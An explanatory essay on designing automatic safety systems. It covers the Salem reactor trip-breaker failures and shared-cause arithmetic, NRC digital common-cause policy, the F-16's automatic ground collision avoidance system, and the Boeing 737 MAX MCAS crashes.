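Low power and quick manual trips made both events harmless. In its reply to Biden, the NRC also considered a complete loss of feedwater at full power with no automatic trip. If operators tripped the reactor within 30 seconds, it would hardly heat up. If they took up to about 75 seconds, the pressure would stay near normal. After about 90 seconds, the pressure could pass 3,200 pounds per square inch (psi), above which valves needed for emergency cooling might deform permanently. With no trip at all, the calculated peak was 3,650 psi for a typical plant of this design, although Westinghouse's figure for Salem was 3,200 psi.

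Operators therefore had about 90 seconds. If the control-room switches had also failed, someone would have had to go to the breakers two floors below, which the NRC expected to take about a minute. Operators could also limit the damage by stopping the turbine. If they did so at 30 seconds, the pressure in the typical plant would peak at about 2,700 even if the rods never dropped.

The crew on 25 February responded in 25 seconds, but ONR's 30-minute rule would give no credit for an operator's response that early. Their task resembled the crane driver's in ONR's exception, with little to diagnose and one obviously safe action. But two successes at low power are weak evidence that crews would reliably do the same at full power. The NRC's later analysis assumed that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten. It estimated the chance of core damage at about 2.3 in 1,000 for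 each event, which is probably too high because the model did not allow for the low power.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Reliability engineers often represent shared causes with the beta-factor model. Let Q be the chance that a channel fails when needed, and let β (beta) be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that disables every channel at once. The chance of a shared failure is βQ, and each channel fails for its own reasons with a chance of (1 − β)Q. For two channels:

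P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands and 5 per cent of failures share a cause, both channels fail together about once in 20,000 demands. Independent channels would fail together once in a million. Shared failures contribute 0.00005 to the combined probability, while separate failures that happen to coincide contribute only 0.0000009. The table shows the effect of design changes.

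| System | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent channels | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two channels, 5 per cent of failures shared | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Three channels, 5 per cent shared | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Two channels, 1 per cent shared | About 1 in 91,000 |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable, 5 per cent shared | About 1 in 200,000 |

A third identical channel makes almost no difference, because the shared cause disables it too. More reliable channels help a great deal in the table, but only because of the assumption that shared failures become rarer in the same proportion, which need not be true. At Salem, for example, a better coil would not have helped, because the problem was a latch that nobody had lubricated.

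The same arithmetic applies to the previous section's four-channel voting system. If 5 per cent of its channel failures disable all four channels, the chance of a missed trip rises more than 100-fold, from about 4 in a million to about 5 in 10,000.

Engineers have trouble estimating β because double failures are rare in well-run plants. The NRC used similar reasoning in its analysis of Salem. It put the chance of one breaker failing at 1.5 in 1,000, and the chance of the other failing if the first did at 19 per cent. The chance of both failing was therefore about 2.8 in 10,000, again more than 100 times the figure for independent breakers.

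Biden asked how such an improbable event could happen twice in three days. An earlier federal study had put the chance of a failed trip at 3.6 in 100,000 demands, which would make the chance of two independent failures in a row about 1 in a billion. But the two failures were not independent of each other either. Nobody repaired the breakers after 22 February, so another failure was likely at the next demand. The NRC also warned that plants might differ more than such studies implied, depending on how well they maintained their equipment. An industry average was therefore a poor guide to the risk from Salem's two neglected breakers.

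### The 1984 rule

Since the late 1960s, regulators had worried that a reactor might fail to shut down. Reactor manufacturers objected that the proposed remedies cost too much for such an unlikely event, and a group of 20 utilities eventually proposed its own rule. The NRC's latest draft rule was about 95 per cent complete when Salem's breakers stuck. The NRC adopted the final rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in June 1984.

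The rule requires equipment that differs from the normal trip system and is independent of it. What the equipment must do depends on the type of plant:

- In every pressurised water reactor, it must automatically start the backup feedwater supply and stop the turbine when conditions indicate a failed trip. This limits the pressure without inserting the rods.
- Pressurised water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a different system for cutting power to the rods.
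- Boiling water reactors need an alternative way to drive the rods in, a system for injecting a boron solution that absorbs neutrons, and an automatic trip of the pumps that circulate water through the core.

The rules do not require Westinghouse plants such as Salem to have the additional system for dropping the rods. The NRC had considered requiring different breakers in these plants, and told Biden that this change would have made the manual trip at Salem unnecessary. The pressure calculations probably help explain the lighter requirement, since stopping the turbine keeps a Westinghouse plant well below the dangerous pressure even with the rods out.

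Westinghouse plants did have to make a smaller change. The NRC's *Issue 75* records that in July 1983 the agency required them and Babcock & Wilcox plants to send the automatic signal to the shunt coils as well. With this change, the system would have tripped the reactor on both days at Salem. But both coils still open the same breaker, so a jam elsewhere in the breaker could prevent either from opening it.

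The 1984 rule requires diversity only from the sensor's output onwards, so the normal and backup systems may use the same sensors. A misleading reading from a shared sensor could then cause both to fail.

The *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983) of an NRC advisory committee record that J. Ebersole suggested examining all reactor safety systems, not only the trip system, for potential common failures. The NRC did order plants to check their other safety systems for the same undervoltage devices, which would find another sticking latch but not a different shared cause of failure.

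### Identical software

Two copies of a program are even more alike than two breakers. Breaker latches wear at different rates, so a test can find one bad latch before the other sticks. If every channel runs the same code, a design error is present in all of them from the start and may stay hidden until an unusual input triggers it in all of them at once, and replacing a failed channel with another copy does not remove the error.

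The NRC tells its reviewers how to assess common-cause failure in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (revision 9, 2024). It treats identical copies of software, identical requirements and unnoticed interactions between channels as sources of vulnerability. An applicant can remove a potential common failure from consideration by showing that different parts of the system can each perform the safety function and do not share the flaw. These parts must not share power supplies, memory or engineering tools whose failure could affect both. Separately written programs are one way to seek diversity, but experiments discussed later show that they can still fail together.

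Testing is another option, but the standard requires engineers to try every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between operating modes. Ten sensors with 4,096 possible readings each have more than a trillion trillion trillion combinations, even ignoring order. Exhaustive testing is therefore realistic only for very simple devices.

If an applicant cannot rule out a common failure, it can show that the consequences remain acceptable. In this analysis, the applicant assumes that the digital system fails during each event in the plant's safety report, but may use realistic plant conditions instead of the most pessimistic ones. Otherwise, the applicant can provide a different way to perform the function or compensate for its loss. The equipment required by the 1984 rule can do this if it is not vulnerable to the same software error and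 can respond to the event.

The NRC had followed a policy on such failures since 1993. In August 2022 its executive director for operations asked the commissioners to let applicants also use risk estimates, which could justify having no diverse automatic backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*). The commissioners approved the request, SECY-22-0076, with edits on 25 May 2023.

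The resulting text appears in a memorandum by Veil (2023), *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*. An applicant must show that a common failure "can be reasonably prevented or mitigated or is not risk significant". If the failure is risk significant and other measures are inadequate, the applicant must provide a diverse backup. Applicants can still use the older approach based on realistic analysis of each event.

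The decision makes sense where a failure would do little harm, but it gives more weight to estimates that are hard to make. The NRC holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these software failures are. It warns reviewers that some plants' risk models leave out details of digital components and the connections between systems. An applicant could avoid part of the problem by assuming the software fails and calculating how much the risk rises. That calculation deserves much more confidence than an argument that the software will almost never fail.

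### When an operator can be the backup

Under the 2023 policy, a person can provide the diverse backup if manual action is possible "within an acceptable timeframe". The NRC's criteria for manual action set no fixed time limit, because the time available depends on how quickly the event develops. The applicant must use a human-factors evaluation to show that operators can reliably perform the action in that time.

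The operator's equipment must also be unaffected by the failure that disabled the automatic system. The NRC gives the example of connecting manual controls downstream of the equipment that could fail, so that the operator's command does not pass through the faulty software. Operators must be able to reach the controls during the event, and the controls and displays must work under those conditions.

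Salem's manual switch worked because it reached the shunt coils, which the automatic signal did not. If it had operated only the undervoltage coils, the same stuck latches would have defeated the backup too, even though a person triggered it.

Failed software can also display false readings, and an operator who relies on them may do nothing or take the wrong action. The policy therefore calls for independent and diverse displays and controls in the main control room for the most important safety functions, such as stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core. These displays and controls need not use dedicated wiring, and an applicant may propose another arrangement that is equally safe.

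### The cost of adding diversity

Adding a second, different system adds equipment that can act when it should not. If two systems can each trip a reactor, and each does so needlessly once in 20 years, together they cause a needless trip about once in 10 years. The second system also needs maintenance, and the two may send conflicting commands to the same valve.

The NRC accepts that needless action can be worse than no action. One example in its guidance is a fault that starts only part of the emergency cooling system while the displays show that all of it has started. Operators may take longer to find and correct this than a complete failure to start. Reviewers must therefore consider partial and unnecessary actions. Where systems share equipment, they must also check that safety commands take priority.

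A 2020 public comment, *Treatment of Spurious Actuations in Branch Technical Position 7-19*, objected that related NRC guidance listed failures to consider but gave no method for evaluating them and no acceptance criteria. The 2024 revision of *Branch Technical Position 7-19* gives a criterion. If a needless action remains possible, its consequences must stay within the limits already accepted for the plant. The applicant need not assume that an unrelated accident happens at the same time.

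Strict requirements can also delay better equipment. *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence, 2022) lists potential software failures and slow licensing among the barriers to digital systems in nuclear plants. The NRC has responded in part by allowing applicants to rely on alternatives to a new safety-grade system: suitable existing equipment, an operator or, since 2023, a sound argument that the risk is low.

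The complexity objection seems weaker for a reactor trip than for systems that inject water or move valves, because those systems can cause an accident if they act at the wrong time.

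## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 from the pilot, flies it clear of the ground and then gives control back. Such a system can cause an accident by acting at the wrong time, but the US Air Force installed it because pilots kept flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which accident investigators call controlled flight into terrain. The pilot may be disoriented, distracted or unconscious, and a warning helps only someone who can respond to it.

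*Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) traces work on the system back to the 1980s. The work gained momentum in 2003, when US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld challenged military leaders to halve preventable accidents. An analysis then found that flying into the ground killed more fighter pilots than anything else. The Air Force fielded the system in 2014.

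### How a recovery works

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a computer can't treat every descent as an emergency. Auto GCAS instead repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an escape began now. The escape is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5-g pull-up, in which the pilot feels five times their normal weight. The system does nothing as long as that path would clear the ground.

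The computer checks the predicted path against a stored map of ground heights. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes how open-source software of the same type does this. The software takes a series of points along the path and looks up the highest ground within a circle around each one, because the aircraft's position is never exactly known. It then adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet to allow for errors in the position, the map and the prediction, and for height lost while the computers calculate. If any point on the path is lower than the ground plus the buffer, an escape is due.

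The F-16's system makes its prediction with a simplified model of the aircraft. To compensate, the designers added a half-second delay to the prediction, in which the aircraft stays on its present course before the escape begins.

Five seconds before an automatic recovery is due to start, two chevrons appear at the sides of the pilot's head-up display. They move together and meet as an X when the recovery starts. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up until it is climbing steeply enough to clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. If the pilot is still unconscious, the recovery has only given them more time to wake up, because Auto GCAS cannot land the aircraft (a later section covers systems that can).

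Automatic ground collision avoidance depends on the system's terrain map. Gahan describes a Norwegian C-130J transport that hit a mountain in Sweden, killing all five people aboard. The aircraft had a terrain warning system, but it had no data for terrain north of 60 degrees latitude, where the crew was flying. An automatic avoidance system with the same gap would have had no terrain data to compare with the aircraft's predicted path.

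### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The Air Force designs all its ground collision avoidance systems to three requirements, in this order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) divides the first requirement into three conditions: the recovery must not injure the pilot or overstress the airframe, it must not send the aircraft out of control, and the pilot must be able to intervene.

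To avoid doing harm, the system also switches itself off when it can't rely on its data. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives the example of the sensors that measure the aircraft's orientation. If they showed an inverted aircraft as upright, an automatic pull-up would drive it into the ground, so the software blocks the recovery when it can't verify their readings.

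Unlike Auto GCAS, a reactor's protection system treats a missing signal as a reason to trip. A needless trip does little harm, but a violent manoeuvre made in error near the ground or another aircraft can kill. If Auto GCAS switches itself off, the pilot is still flying the aircraft, with the same protection every F-16 pilot had before 2014.

Avoiding interference should rank above avoiding a crash mainly because pilots stop using systems that bother them. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore ground collision warnings or turned the systems off, and that false warnings were the main limitation of the technology at the time. If a system could prevent 98 per cent of collisions but pilots found it so annoying that they turned it off for half their flying, it would prevent only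 49 per cent, assuming the risk is the same on every flight. A system that could prevent 90 per cent and was left on would prevent all 90. According to the FAA VAIL Project, repeated needless recoveries could also distract or disorient a pilot.

Doing nothing can itself cause harm when the pilot is unconscious, and for that pilot only the third requirement matters. But the same dive may be an emergency with one pilot and a normal manoeuvre with another, and a system that intervened whenever the pilot might be unconscious would intervene constantly. Auto GCAS does not have to determine the pilot's condition, because it waits until a capable pilot would already have pulled up. The ranking therefore reduces protection only slightly, provided that the system can wait that long and still avoid the ground.

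Pilots can override the recovery, whereas ONR restricts operators' power to override a working safety system. A wrong automatic manoeuvre can be as deadly as a missing one, which makes an override more valuable. But an override also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a correct recovery. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA on fitting such systems to light aircraft, proposes reducing this risk with visual and audible alerts that pilots can't easily confuse with ordinary autopilot messages.

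### How late is late enough

How long the system should wait depends on pilots' opinions as well as on physics, because a nuisance is any warning or recovery that the pilot considers unnecessary. In 1998 only one criterion existed for separating valid warnings from nuisances, and Huffman and colleagues showed how to apply it. In flight tests during the F-16 programme, pilots seldom considered an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

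A gentle pull-up has to start earlier than a hard one, and pilots may consider it unnecessary because they could have waited and pulled harder. Altunkaya and Özkol report a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive". In their mathematical version, at least one control goes to its permitted maximum and the aircraft's closest approach to the ground exactly equals the buffer, so a recovery that leaves more room has started too early.

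Test crews use similar times to decide how dangerous a planned dive is. LeClair and colleagues describe the US Air Force's usual bands, which measure how long a pilot has to notice an error and still recover:

| Time to spare | How flight testers treat it |
|---|---|
| More than 8 seconds | Routine, low risk |
| Less than 4 seconds | Medium risk |
| Less than 2.5 seconds | High risk |
| Less than 1.5 seconds | Only with a well-tested and trusted automatic recovery system |

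LeClair and colleagues caution that nobody has statistically validated the crash probabilities for these bands. The probabilities also apply to attentive test pilots who have planned the dive.

A worked example shows why a warning cannot do the same job. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground, with its wings level, at 800 feet per second (about 470 knots). It loses 400 feet of height every second. If its speed stays constant and the pull-up reaches full strength at once, the height it loses before levelling out is:

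height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

Here V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 feet per second squared), n is the strength of the pull in multiples of g, and γ (gamma) is the dive angle. The aircraft loses about 650 feet in a 5-g pull. The half-second delay adds 200 feet, and an assumed buffer adds another 150, so the system acts at 1,000 feet.

| Height above ground | What happens |
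|---|---|
| 3,000 feet | The chevrons appear |
| 2,800 feet | A warning has to sound here to give the pilot five seconds to react and keep the same buffer |
| 1,500 feet | A pilot who is diving on purpose pulls up |
| 1,250 feet | 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible |
| 1,000 feet | Auto GCAS acts |
| 650 feet | An immediate 5-g pull-up would only just miss the ground |

The five seconds in the second row is the time FAA guidance assumes a pilot needs to react to a cockpit alert to avoid another aircraft. A warning that allows for this delay sounds in every deliberate dive of this kind, about three seconds before the pilot means to pull up, so pilots would soon learn to ignore it. Auto GCAS never acts in those dives, because the pilot has pulled up before the aircraft reaches 1,000 feet.

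An aircraft still diving at 1,000 feet has about 0.9 seconds before it is too low to recover. The US Navy's warning system for its fighters assumes that a pilot takes 1.3 seconds to start responding, which would be too late. The F-16's automatic system therefore takes nothing useful away from the pilot by acting at that point.

The 1.5 seconds seems to be the time left before recovery becomes impossible, which is how LeClair and colleagues define reaction time. Gahan describes it as the time until impact, but in this example an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact on an unchanged course would be at 600 feet, already too low to recover.

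A fixed minimum height would not work, because the height needed varies widely with dive angle and bank. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the aircraft loses about 2,300 feet in the pull-up alone, and the system would have to act at about 2,800 feet. If the aircraft in the 30-degree dive were banked and took a second to roll upright, it would need roughly another 400 feet.

Sweden's Gripen fighter has a similar system that tells the pilot to pull up, both on the display and aloud, 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before the automatic recovery. An alert pilot has time to respond, but the warning causes some of the nuisance that the F-16's silent chevrons avoid. The Swedish Air Force often flies the Gripen at low level and has been trying to reduce the safety buffer.

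### The record since 2014

The clearest test of the system came when it recovered an F-16 whose pilot was unconscious and could not have responded to any warning. Jackman (2016) reported the head-up display recording of the event in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*. The recovery was the fourth confirmed save since the Air Force introduced the system in late 2014. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and Altunkaya and Özkol cite research that puts the resulting incapacitation at 28 seconds in total. The aircraft in the worked example would lose 11,200 feet in that time if its course did not change.

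By 2018 the system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 11 pilots, citing Wetsig (2021). An earlier projection was that the system would save nine pilots, 11 aircraft and $400 million over the F-16's remaining service life, so it passed the projected number of pilots within about seven years.

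Counting an activation as a save depends partly on a judgement about what would have happened without it. Some of the conscious pilots might have recovered at the last moment, though the system is designed to leave very little time for that. The unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed.

According to the FAA VAIL Project, which promotes the technology, no F-16 has flown into the ground in this way in the more than eight years since the Air Force installed the system. The claim does not cover crashes with other causes, such as engine failure. The development team had expected Auto GCAS to prevent 98 per cent of these accidents, so some should eventually happen. A system that works 98 per cent of the time has about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row, but one that works 90 per cent of the time still has about a one-in-three chance. The record is therefore good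 evidence that the system works, but it does little to confirm the 98 per cent figure.

Nuisance activations still occur. LeClair and colleagues, some of whom had tested the system on the F-16 and F-35, say the military requires low nuisance rates but expects some needless activations because of technical limits and the demands of combat missions.

### Adapting the system to light aircraft

Private flying has far more of these accidents. Hook and colleagues report that accidents in US general aviation (mostly small personal aircraft) killed 414 people in 2019. They cite research suggesting that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26 per cent of the fatal accidents, or about 110 deaths a year. The FAA has sponsored several projects to adapt the military technology.

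A light aircraft can't climb away from terrain as an F-16 does, because it has much less power for its weight. At 120 knots and a climb rate of 600 feet per minute, it gains one foot of height for every 20 feet it travels, so a fairly gentle hillside can rise faster than the aircraft climbs. But slow aircraft can turn tightly, and at the same speed and a bank of 45 degrees, the turn radius is about 1,300 feet. Flying straight ahead over that distance would gain the aircraft only about 65 feet of height.

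The software for light aircraft therefore predicts three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It waits until all three paths are blocked and then flies the one that stayed open longest, a method called "last man standing". The extra paths reduce unnecessary recoveries because one blocked path no longer triggers a recovery. Gahan tested a version with five paths on a Learjet standing in for large military transports. The predicted paths were less accurate than the team's criteria required, but when the computer updated them at its fastest rate, 12.5 times a second, the aircraft cleared the terrain in every test, measured against the stored map rather than the actual ground.

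Gentler recoveries also have to start earlier. Certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, and a 2-g pull in the F-16 example would lose about 2,500 feet instead of 650. Slow aircraft lose far less height in a pull-up, but their pilots are likely to need longer to react than test pilots. LeClair and colleagues consider activation with 4 to 10 seconds to spare acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot. This weakens the argument that justified intervention in the F-16, because an alert pilot can still act in that time. The margin is reasonable only if normal flying rarely comes so close to the ground.

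Ground collision avoidance software can intervene often around airports. Hook and colleagues replayed the recorded tracks of Cessna 172 flights near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles County through avoidance software written by NASA. They used 8,241 flight segments from January to April 2021, totalling about 3,377 hours. The software would have intervened at least once in 34 per cent of the segments, and 6,757 times altogether, or about twice per flight hour. Most of these interventions would have occurred near runways, many while pilots practised landing and taking off again without stopping.

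The software already blocked recoveries inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In the March data, this cut the activations from 3,482 to 1,819. Many of the remaining activations came just outside a rectangle, as the aircraft lined up to land. An approach to a runway closely resembles a descent into the ground, so the software needs some sign of the pilot's intention to tell them apart. Lowered landing gear can provide that sign on some aircraft, but on most Cessna 172s the gear is always down.

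The replay probably overstates the problem somewhat. The tracks did not record bank angle, so the researchers calculated it, and they left out the wind. Errors in recorded position or height caused some false activations, and a few others were justified because the pilot was flying dangerously low. LeClair and colleagues tested a different version of the NASA software in 53 flights. They reported few nuisance activations but also found critical deficiencies in the software. Their flights totaled only 61 hours, so the replay is better evidence of how the software would behave in ordinary training.

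The same software was much better at preventing crashes. Hook and colleagues simulated a Cessna 172 in more than 60,000 randomly generated situations, and the software prevented a collision in 98.45 per cent of them. It did best with right turns (98.78 per cent) and worst with left turns (96.61 per cent), for which its predicted path was less accurate. Many of the failures happened when the aircraft was flying close to its stalling speed in very mountainous terrain. The software therefore did well on the Air Force's third requirement but badly on its second, which the Air Force ranks as more important.

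LeClair and colleagues suggest that a recovery should fail at most once in 1,000 attempts, but the simulated failure rate was about 15 times that. The comparison is harsh because the random scenarios include situations that few pilots would enter. In places they also state the limit as once in 1,000 flight hours, which even software that never prevented a collision would meet, since US general aviation has about one fatal accident of any kind per 100,000 hours.

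A "risk ratio", borrowed from systems that keep aircraft apart, measures the overall benefit. It divides the ground collisions expected with the system by those expected without it. Suppose 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. With it, ten still crash in situations it was never designed for, two crash because the recovery fails, and the system itself causes one crash. The ratio is 13/100, or 0.13, and anything below one is an improvement.

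The ratio gives a crash that the system caused the same weight as one it failed to prevent. LeClair and colleagues do not think regulators should weigh them equally, and they propose a stricter limit for false activations that create a risk of collision: one per 100,000 flight hours when cruising and one per 10,000 near airports. The limit near airports still seems lenient, because if one in ten of those activations killed someone, the system would cause fatal accidents there at about the rate that general aviation now has from all causes. They also argue that the software should suppress most activations during take-off and landing, which would reduce this risk.

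The design also limits what a wrong command can do. The avoidance software sends its instructions to a separate autopilot, which moves the controls only at its normal rates, so faulty software cannot push them to their limits. In clear daylight, the pilot would probably notice the error and disconnect the system. LeClair and colleagues rate the same fault as hazardous in cloud, where the pilot would first have to compare several instruments to find out whether the ground was really there. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system opposed its pilots' commands, as the reason designers must also show that a safety system will not cause crashes.

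## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic action judged less dangerous than it was

The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the crew. It opposed the pilots and played a part in two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Boeing had considered a false activation of MCAS years earlier and concluded that crews could handle it.

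### What MCAS was for

A 737 pilot raises or lowers the nose by moving the control column, which works the elevators on the tail. The elevators are attached to a larger surface, the horizontal stabiliser, whose angle determines how the aircraft flies when nobody is pushing or pulling the column. Pilots adjust this angle, which is called trimming the aircraft, with electric switches on the control wheel or by turning a separate wheel by hand. If the stabiliser is set much too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull hard just to fly level, and the elevators may be too weak to compensate.

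The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' report on Lion Air 610, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Certification rules did not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

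MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed, the software moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, then moved it back when the angle fell. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with their trim switches, but it acted again five seconds after they released the switches if the measured angle was still too high.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight. If that sensor read 20 degrees too high, MCAS would respond to normal flight as if the aircraft were about to stall. Lowering the nose could not correct a false reading, so MCAS could act again each time the pilots trimmed.

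Boeing also disabled an override that pilots would naturally use. Pulling back on a 737's control column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but it did not while MCAS was active. Boeing presumably made this change because pilots would already be pulling back in the manoeuvres it designed MCAS for.

### How it passed the safety assessment

In late 2012 Boeing's pilots tested false activations in a full-motion simulator. At that stage a single activation could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees of the 4.2 degrees available nose-down. Boeing rated the failure as major in normal flight, two classes below catastrophic. It used the more serious rating, hazardous, only for manoeuvres that an airliner can perform but seldom does.

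The major rating depended on what pilots would do. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

- Pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
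- They would immediately trim away any extra force on the column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had memorised. The one for a runaway stabiliser includes moving two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim.

Following FAA guidance, Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, whereas European nuclear regulators generally allow operators 30 minutes. The four assumptions were consistent with FAA rules, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft.

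Because the rating was only "major", Boeing did not have to trace the effects of each component's failure or work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. KNKT concluded that tracing the effects of component failures could have revealed the dependence on one sensor. The rating also did not require a second sensor.

The failure rates seemed to justify that design. KNKT estimated that the sensors had failed about once in a million flight hours on the MAX. That rate is within the limit for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one. However, the estimate is based on a single failure. Over 17 years, 737s of all types had 25 false or unexplained stall warnings around take-off, mostly because of these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one in 10 million hours, roughly the limit for a hazardous failure.

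KNKT argues that a hazardous rating would generally have meant using two sensors. Based on the longer record, though, one sensor might have come close to meeting the numerical target. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design under the FAA's single-failure rule.

### How the limit on harm disappeared

In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer at low speed to 2.5 degrees, to improve handling near a stall. It left the high-speed limit at about 0.65 degrees.

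The larger limit also meant that MCAS could still be moving the stabiliser after the pilot was assumed to respond. MCAS moved it by about 0.27 degrees per second, so a movement of 0.6 degrees took just over two seconds and ended before the assumed response. A movement of 2.5 degrees took more than nine seconds and would continue for six seconds after that response unless the pilot used the trim switches.

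Boeing reviewed the failure again and kept the major rating. It reasoned that the high-speed case was the most dangerous and had hardly changed, and it rated the new low-speed case as minor. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing tested the low-speed case in a simulator at the maximum low-speed authority of 2.5 degrees.

Even the 2.5-degree limit applied only to each activation, not to their total. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than one, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each movement completely, returning the stabiliser to its starting position every time.

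Suppose instead that a pilot reverses only 60 per cent of each movement, and that the full 4.2 degrees are available at the start. With the new limit, each cycle leaves the stabiliser one degree further nose-down, and it reaches its stop during the third activation. With the original limit, it would not reach the stop until the sixteenth. If the pilot reversed none of the movement but kept resetting MCAS with brief touches of the switch, the stabiliser would reach its stop during the second activation under the new limit.

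KNKT identified three ways to recover. Pilots could stop using the trim switches so that MCAS would not reset, hold them long enough to undo the whole movement, or use the cutout switches. Short corrections were dangerous because they reset MCAS without undoing the whole movement, but pilots had no way of knowing this because their manuals did not mention MCAS. Boeing first proposed leaving the system out of the manual in March 2016, the month it raised the limit. It argued that MCAS ran in the background, crews were not expected to encounter it, and existing procedures covered its failure, and the FAA agreed to leave it out.

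### Lion Air 610

The day before the accident, engineers had fitted a left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted off the runway and continued for most of the flight. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, and several warnings appeared. The alert for a disagreement between the two sensors did not, because Boeing had not enabled it correctly.

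MCAS first acted just under two minutes after take-off, when the flaps finished retracting. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, but he used the trim switches only after the stabiliser had been moving for ten seconds. The crew then extended the flaps, which prevented MCAS from acting, but retracted them again about two minutes later without discussing it.

MCAS then acted more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet by trimming after each activation, but never told the first officer he was doing so. The first officer was reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he had struggled to find, and answering air traffic controllers. The controllers gave the crew eight heading changes after the crew reported a flight control problem. About a minute before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer.

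The table follows KNKT's timeline from that point. Lower trim figures mean the stabiliser is further nose-down, and the captain had mostly kept the figure above 5.

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS acts for | Trim falls to | Pull on the column | First officer then trims nose-up for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | Not given | 1 second |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 pounds | 5 seconds in total |
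| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |

In these four cycles, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. The force on the control column later reached 103 pounds. Certification rules allow up to 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a sustained one. By his last correction, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

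A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening and landed safely. They used the cutout switches only after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations. The captain had the advantage of knowing that engineers had just replaced the sensor, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned him that the aircraft was diving. When the captain turned the electric trim back on, the problem returned almost at once, which confirmed its source.

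### Ethiopian Airlines 302

By March 2019 pilots knew more about the danger. In November 2018 the FAA had ordered airlines to add the effects of a faulty sensor to the runaway-stabiliser procedure, and to instruct crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

Shortly after Ethiopian 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's stick shaker activated, the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and a master caution light came on. After the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. MCAS acted again five seconds after he released the trim switches. He fully reversed this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

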